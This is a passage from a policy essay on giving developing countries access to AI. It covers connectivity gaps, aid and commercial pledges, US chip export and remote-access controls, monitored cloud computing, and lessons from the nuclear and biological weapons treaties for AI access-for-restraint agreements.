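Internet access explains part of the difference. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of city dwellers in the region had internet access, compared with 12% of rural people. A new data centre in the capital does not help a rural clinic that lacks an internet connection or steady electricity. Women in the region were also 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet, so an app for expectant mothers could fail to reach many of them.

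Skills and local data are scarce too. A hospital needs someone who can install an AI triage assistant and notice when its advice is wrong. Most leading models work best in English, so developers also need text and speech in the languages patients speak. Cohere's Aya project has collected such data for dozens of neglected languages. Donors could pay for data collection and nurses' training with very little risk of helping someone build a weapon.

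The World Bank recommends that countries use "small AI", meaning affordable tools for particular local needs, while they build up the rest of what AI requires. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, similarly argues that indebted governments have little money for costly AI industries and would do better to help businesses use the technology.

The best argument for placing chips in developing countries is that skills and chips depend on each other. Engineers learn by building things, and they leave if they have nothing to build with. A few hundred chips at a national university might keep some of them at home, even if renting computing power abroad would be cheaper per calculation.

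### What governments and companies have promised

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also asked for ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI fund of $3 billion, about the price of one frontier-scale computing cluster. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva that July, lets every government speak but can't tax AI companies or allocate chips.

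| Programme | Amount | What kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| UN global AI fund | $3 billion | Target for voluntary contributions |
| Africa AI Fund, proposed in Kigali in 2025 | $60 billion | Target for public, private and charitable money |
| AI for development in Africa, from Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others, 2023 | $100 million | Aid commitment |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Pledge |
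| US Export-Import Bank, January 2020 to September 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Authorised finance for buying American AI |
| 50,000 chips in Armenia | $4 billion | Investment under way |
| Google in India | $15 billion | Commercial commitment |
| OpenAI's "Stargate Argentina" | $25 billion | Commercial proposal |

The last three figures come from Lokshin, and the aid and export figures from Dennis and colleagues. The commercial sums are far larger than the aid, but they aren't gifts. A company that builds a data centre in India will sell the capacity to whoever pays, and Indian hospitals may not be among the buyers. Targets and pledges are also weak evidence of how much money has reached anyone.

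The United States mainly wants to sell AI technology to other countries. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote exports of complete American packages, including chips, cloud services and models, with government help in financing them. Buyers may get good technology quickly, but each part of the package ties them to American suppliers.

The same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, which it presents as a way to share AI with developing countries. Its earlier Global AI Governance Initiative also promised help with infrastructure. But China is short of chips itself, so it can share models and training courses more easily than large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

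Cassava Technologies announced in 2025 that it would install thousands of Nvidia chips in Africa, first in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. ORF Middle East counts Kenya among the countries planning gigawatt-scale data centres. A centre of that size costs nearly $40 billion, more than a quarter of what Kenya's economy produces in a year, so foreign companies would almost certainly have to pay for it and would expect to control it.

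### How chip controls affect other countries

The United States aims its chip controls mainly at China, but Chinese companies can use chips in other countries, so the controls extend to those countries too. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a January 2025 rule would have allowed the largest chip clusters only for buyers and countries that accepted security conditions. That May, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

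An older rule still requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company's data centre is. The Commerce Department restated the rule in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, including Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan, which are among the poorest in the world.

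American officials have good reason to watch for chip smuggling through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, though the range is very wide.

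Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also controlled remote use of advanced chips. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so they did not need to import them. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

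A developing country could lose in two ways. A new data centre often needs one large customer to cover its costs, and it may now have to choose between a Chinese customer and an uncomplicated supply of American chips. The hospital network may also wait longer for better open models. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The delay could also help a hospital with unrepaired software, because defenders would have more time before the next powerful open model arrives.

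For most poor countries, chip controls are probably not the main obstacle. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examined what Brazil and Mexico would need to train national models. Every version required far fewer chips than the 50,000 suggested as a ceiling in recent policy debates. Inefficient hardware and weak power grids were bigger problems. The study predates the November rule, but that rule concerns centres with Chinese customers, and a national project needn't have any.

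### Can monitored cloud access serve both aims?

A supplier could rent out computing power and watch for dangerous uses. It would check who its customers are and monitor how many chips each job uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. Training a large model ties up thousands of chips for weeks, which looks very different from running a model that answers nurses' questions. American licences for chip exports to China already require some of this. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, applicants must have procedures to screen remote users, and cloud providers need permission to pass model weights trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't name.

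This kind of monitoring would be good at catching someone training a powerful new model but much worse at catching someone running an existing one, because a hacking agent may use no more chips than a triage assistant. If the supplier read what customers type, it would be reading patients' records, so it would do better to monitor only the pattern of use and accept that it will miss smaller abuses.

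*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes putting safeguards in computing hardware, so that developers can publish weights widely while the machines that run them check for compliance. If it worked, this would remove much of the conflict over open models. But Dennis and colleagues say that controls built into chips still need substantial research, and the millions of chips already in use don't have them.

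The main objection to monitored access is that whoever can stop a dangerous job can usually stop every other job too. In June 2026 a letter from Washington led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Richardson and colleagues tell American policymakers that they can regulate chips already abroad through data-centre operators, which is what a foreign health ministry would fear. A supplier could also threaten to withdraw access to win an unrelated diplomatic argument. Dennis and colleagues add that if a country plans around promised help and the help stops, it can end up more vulnerable than if nobody had offered it.

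Owning the chips reduces this dependence but doesn't end it, because the country still has to import replacement chips and usually AI models as well. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments support in their national interest, but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of these projects.

A country can get most of the benefit of both owning chips and renting computing power by deciding which services must keep running if a supplier cuts it off. A hospital network, for example, could run its triage assistant on a few chips of its own and rent monitored computing power for work that can wait, such as adapting a model to a local language. Its cloud contract could let the supplier suspend a suspicious job immediately but require three months' notice before closing the account. An order from the supplier's government might override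 that contract, but the triage assistant would still run on the network's own chips.

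## Could access to AI be exchanged for restraint, as with nuclear energy?

Governments that control chips and models could share them if recipients agree to give up dangerous uses and allow inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which has 191 members, sets up a similar exchange for nuclear technology.

### What each side gave

The treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, but they promise not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody is diverting material from reactors and laboratories to make a bomb.

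In return, Article IV confirms that members have an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members also agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help must consider the needs of developing countries. Thirty-one countries have nuclear power. Many more use radiation to treat cancer, preserve food or sterilise insects that spread disease.

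The right is narrower than the word "inalienable" suggests. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, points out that the treaty recognises a right states already had, and protects it only for programmes that obey the treaty's other articles. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, so he is well informed but not neutral.

### Does the right cover enrichment?

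Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to the 3–5% that most power reactors need, or to the roughly 90% that bombs usually use. The same machines can do both, and a plant has done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90% by the time it reaches 5%. Enrichment therefore poses the same difficulty as finding software flaws, where defenders and attackers take nearly all the same steps.

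The treaty doesn't mention enrichment. During the negotiations, several countries proposed adding an explicit right to fuel-making technology and a duty to supply fuel, but the other negotiators didn't adopt their amendments. The United States told those countries and its own Senate that members could enrich uranium under inspection. Goodman concludes that the treaty generally permits enrichment for peaceful purposes but doesn't oblige anyone to provide the technology. Montana's right to compute similarly protects people who own chips but doesn't supply any.

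Iran has tested this reading more than any other country. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had been doing nuclear work in secret, and its board later found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, far above what power stations need. Pandey (2026), an Indian analyst, thinks Iran's claim to a right to enrich is unusual but maybe not entirely wrong, and notes that the 2015 nuclear deal accepted Iranian enrichment under inspection.

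The argument resumed at the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. In a committee meeting recorded by the United Nations, Britain said the treaty gives no standalone right to enrich uranium. Iran replied that the treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment and that the right to peaceful use is subject to no conditions. Iran is correct about the ceiling, but its claim that the right is unconditional contradicts Article IV, which requires peaceful use to conform with the ban on acquiring weapons.

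The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a major obstacle was a line declaring that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the main cause, but suggests that the conference might have failed anyway for another reason.

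*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that indifference to the final draft was widespread, even among the treaty's traditional supporters, because negotiators had removed or weakened so much of it. The treaty remains in force, and its members will next review it in 2031. But after nearly sixty years, they still disagree about what one side received in the exchange.

### Did the suppliers take back what they promised?

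In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body that agrees on guidelines for nuclear exports. These go further than the treaty, since they also cover dual-use equipment and are especially strict about enrichment.

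Developing countries complain that a group of suppliers is taking away what a treaty gave them. China belongs to the group but has sided with the developing countries at the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support, according to Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*.

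The suppliers reply that controls make trade possible. A company is more willing to sell a reactor if it knows the rules and trusts that the buyer won't use it to make bombs. Canada, Norway and Japan defended export controls with this argument at the 2026 conference. The negotiating history also supports the suppliers' position, because the United States made clear in the 1960s that the "fullest possible exchange" would not override national export laws.

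Goodman sees little evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. The IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than inflation, population growth and new members can explain. The number of countries with nuclear power rose from six to more than thirty. These figures show that the suppliers didn't shut developing countries out, but not which sales they refused or how many buyers never asked. The aid is also modest, about $800,000 a year per treaty member if divided equally.

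France, one of the suppliers, conceded part of the complaint in 2004 when it suggested that the rules might be too strict for equipment that isn't sensitive. In 2008, the suppliers also reduced the reward for joining the treaty when they exempted India from their usual conditions and the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. India could then trade in nuclear goods while keeping its bombs and staying outside the treaty.

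### The same quarrel over biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons, and its Article X copies the nuclear treaty's wording almost exactly. Members undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents. As with nuclear technology, a smaller group controls the exports. The Australia Group first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and its members now coordinate export controls on chemicals, dangerous pathogens and equipment such as large fermenters.

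Iran and many non-aligned countries argue that these controls violate Article X and that any restrictions should come from the convention's full membership. The Australia Group's members answer that Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, so they have to check what they export.

Both sides have a harder time proving their case than in the nuclear dispute, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A supplier therefore can't rely on international inspectors to confirm that a fermenter is making vaccine, and an honest buyer has no standard way to prove it. In 2022 the members set up a working group to consider verification and cooperation.

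Biology is in some ways a closer comparison to AI than nuclear energy is. A laboratory can grow any amount of a pathogen from one sample, just as anyone can copy a model from one file, and much of the equipment is ordinary. If an exchange has no inspections, suppliers have to judge buyers by reputation, which puts countries with few allies at a disadvantage. The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex would instead rely on binding contracts with each user.

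### How much did the promise of access achieve?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that the number is low because most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it.

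He gives four reasons for that decision. The United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies on condition that they had no nuclear weapons of their own. Export controls and inspections made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Countries that tried to build one risked sanctions and air strikes. A norm also developed that respectable countries don't seek the bomb. He doesn't list access to peaceful technology as a reason.

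That omission seems reasonable for the countries most likely to build a bomb. A government that fears invasion won't feel safer because it has a power station, but an ally with nuclear weapons may reassure it. Access sometimes made matters worse, as Canada's reactor did in India. American sharing of civilian technology in the 1950s brought many countries closer to being able to make bomb fuel, and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that such programmes caused insecurity.

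The promise probably did more to recruit countries that had no plans for a bomb. They had to accept inspections and a permanently inferior status, and peaceful technology was one of the few things they got in return. A later treaty, the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, provides some evidence for this. Its preamble repeats the right to peaceful use. Some anti-nuclear campaigners wanted to delete those words, but Futter and Samuel (2023) argue in *Accommodating Nutopia* that many developing countries would have refused to sign without them, leaving the ban short of the fifty states it needed to take effect.

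Nearly universal membership strengthened the other pressures, because a country that sought the bomb was breaking a rule that almost every country had accepted. Access may therefore have helped indirectly, by encouraging countries to join. Alliances, threats and inspections probably did more to stop the few countries that were both able and tempted to build a bomb, though we can't know what would have happened during the Cold War without Article IV.

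### What AI agreements would offer

The most detailed proposal to copy the nuclear exchange comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears AI will cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, with a preamble modelled on the NPT's.

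The draft treaty would prohibit training a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training that used 10²² to 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on computing less effective every year.

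In return, members could go on using existing AI and could buy more chips under supervision, while countries outside the treaty couldn't buy them. The website *If Anyone Builds It*, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, describes permission to make and own chips as a reward for joining. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but members could withdraw that too, along with outsiders' access to AI models through programming interfaces.

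The limits would hardly affect the hospital network at first. It could run its triage assistant on 16 chips without a monitored facility, and Amazon's large Ergo model needs only 14 to load. At the speed assumed earlier for such chips, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the level that requires approval and five years to reach the prohibited one. Later, the network would have to do without better medical models that it might otherwise have had.

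This exchange is aimed at future superintelligence more than at the hacking tools that already worry hospitals. Members could keep running models that find software flaws, and according to the draft, controlling how people use existing models would take more invasive measures. The exchange would slow the arrival of more dangerous models, including open ones. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet and propose reaching it in stages.

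Britain has proposed something much milder. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: that humans can notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts check their work, and that AI serves science and medicine while staying out of the hands of "bad actors".

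Burnham offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, but no models, chips or money, so the compact as published is a list of safety standards rather than an exchange. Help with testing would be useful to a country that builds or buys AI. A country with neither chips nor AI developers would gain little by signing, because it would benefit from a safer world either way.

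Other offers of access are conditional on loyalty or have no particular conditions. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, while China called for a global cooperation body. *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026) reports that in July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it had proposed a year earlier, with 29 founding countries.

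Competition between suppliers makes it harder to exchange access for restraint. If the United States required inspections in exchange for chips and models and China didn't, a country could avoid inspections by getting them from China. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI exchange would need similar cooperation, which is why MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China.

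### Does the nuclear comparison work?

Much of the disagreement about the comparison disappears once chips and model weights are treated separately.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can suppliers keep it scarce? | Yes | Yes, for now | No |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Yes, if they can find it | No |
| Does it run out or wear out? | Fuel runs out | Within several years | Never |
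| Can inspectors tell safe use from dangerous use? | Often, from the level of enrichment | They may recognise large training runs, but not most misuse | No |
| Who has it? | Governments and closely regulated companies | Mostly large American companies | Anyone who downloads them |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Enriched uranium and plutonium fit that description, but AI has no equivalent. People can copy models and share ideas indefinitely, and companies want many customers.

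Chips are the best candidate for an equivalent. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that governments could easily monitor such a narrow supply chain and that a rival could hardly copy it in secret. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so a country that loses its supplier falls behind even if it keeps the chips it has.

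AI Frontiers accepts that the supply is concentrated but expects this to be temporary, because smugglers already get chips into China, Chinese companies will learn to make better ones, and more efficient algorithms will need fewer. These are good objections to how long the controls would last, but Huawei still produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, so the controls could work for some years. MIRI proposes to deal with more efficient algorithms by banning some research. This has a more serious drawback, because a state that has joined the Covenant would have to justify the ban under the Article 4 test, which is very demanding about limits on the content of research.

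The scarcity of chips can limit who trains the next powerful model, but not who uses a model whose weights are already published. Open models match closed ones within months, so offering chips in exchange for restraint would come too late to limit the dangerous abilities that models already have. It could still limit those of later models if the exchange also applied to the companies that publish weights.

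Inspection would be difficult even for chips. IAEA inspectors originally checked only the sites that countries declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote a stricter agreement, which about 140 states have accepted. AI inspectors would first have to find the chips countries already have. MIRI proposes using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

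Inspectors also need to know what they are looking for. Robichaud notes in Asterisk that people broadly agree on how a safe reactor works and which nuclear activities lead to a bomb, while no such consensus exists for AI. Uranium enriched to 90% is strong evidence of a military purpose, but the number of calculations used to train an AI model is much weaker evidence, because inspectors can't tell from it whether the model can design a virus or only write poetry. The value of a nuclear weapon is also nearly all-or-nothing, since even an old one changes how other countries behave, whereas AI gets gradually more useful as it improves, so any limit on it will look arbitrary and need frequent revision.

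Most countries do without nuclear power, but AI is useful in nearly every office, school and clinic. This civilian demand makes AI a better reward than nuclear energy, but it also means that denying access would hurt many people who have no connection with weapons. Suppliers can trade only what they are able to withhold, and anyone can already download a model good enough for medical triage. They would therefore have to offer chips, restricted models, repairs or engineers' time.

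Private ownership of AI companies makes access harder for a government to guarantee than restraint. In June, a single letter from the US government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Making Anthropic serve Kenyan hospitals at a loss would be much harder, and would probably take a law or public money. A government that signed such a treaty should therefore promise only the access it is prepared to pay for.

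AI Frontiers instead favours regulating uses of AI through existing bodies, on the model of the organisations that set standards for medicines and aviation. This would suit the nurses' assistant well, but it would give less protection against a criminal who downloads a hacking model, because the criminal wouldn't seek safety certification.

### Terms an excluded country could believe

A country with no advanced AI has little restraint to offer in exchange for access, because it has no programme to give up and a threat to train a dangerous model wouldn't frighten anyone. But it can agree to stop smugglers from sending chips through its ports, open its facilities to inspection, and refuse to host unmonitored data centres. These promises matter to the leading states because one country outside the system could shelter a project that everyone else had banned.

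A state that accepts limits on AI should ask for a list of specific benefits in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's phrase "fullest possible exchange" gives no quantity, date or named supplier, so nobody can show that a supplier broke the promise. An AI treaty might guarantee a certain number of monitored chip-hours a year, or a scan and repair of every public hospital's computer systems within six months.

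At the 2026 conference, Cameroon proposed ways to make the nuclear promise firmer. According to the United Nations record of the committee meeting, it wanted any measure limiting peaceful use to be justified under the treaty and regularly reviewed by the members. It also wanted predictable funding for technical aid, with no conditions unrelated to inspection, and no outside arrangement that reduced members' rights. An AI treaty with these terms would prevent a smaller group of countries from quietly adding its own restrictions. Suppliers would object that they sometimes have to act on secret intelligence before a large meeting can agree. The treaty could let them suspend a delivery immediately, followed by a prompt review.

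The country would also need to know that a supplier couldn't cut it off over an unrelated quarrel. In 2004 President George W. Bush offered reliable supplies of reactor fuel to countries that gave up making their own. Some of them suspected a trick to deprive them of the technology. Giving a hospital software repairs instead of the flaw-finding tool is a similar offer and invites the same suspicion. The IAEA has since stocked a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply. A similar reserve for AI could hold spare computing power and copies of models without dangerous capabilities, controlled by a body that no single supplier could overrule.

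Powerful countries would have to accept limits too. The five nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. In May, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned nuclear states not to assume that others will keep their side of the exchange regardless, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

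MIRI's draft is fairer in this respect, because its ban on superintelligence and its limits on training apply to the United States and China too. But those two countries would keep the best existing models and most of the chips, and would at first be the only members of the council governing the agreement. An excluded country should ask for a seat, or at least a vote on any change to the limits.

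Enforcement is the most dangerous part to leave vague. MIRI would start with diplomacy and sanctions but allow members to disrupt a forbidden project by other means if those failed. Iran's case shows how badly governments can disagree about whether a breach justifies force. A small country would want an independent body to confirm a violation before anyone acted, except in emergencies, and a rule that sanctions never shut down hospitals' systems. It should also remember that Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for economic help and for security assurances from countries including Russia, which later invaded it.

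The order of delivery also matters, because inspectors can arrive within weeks, while a data centre takes years to build and a government can cancel the funding after an election. The hospital network's country could ask to receive the repairs and the first chips before it opened its facilities to inspectors, and to receive later deliveries after each round of inspection. If the supplier stopped paying, the country could stop the inspections, though it would then risk losing replacement chips too.
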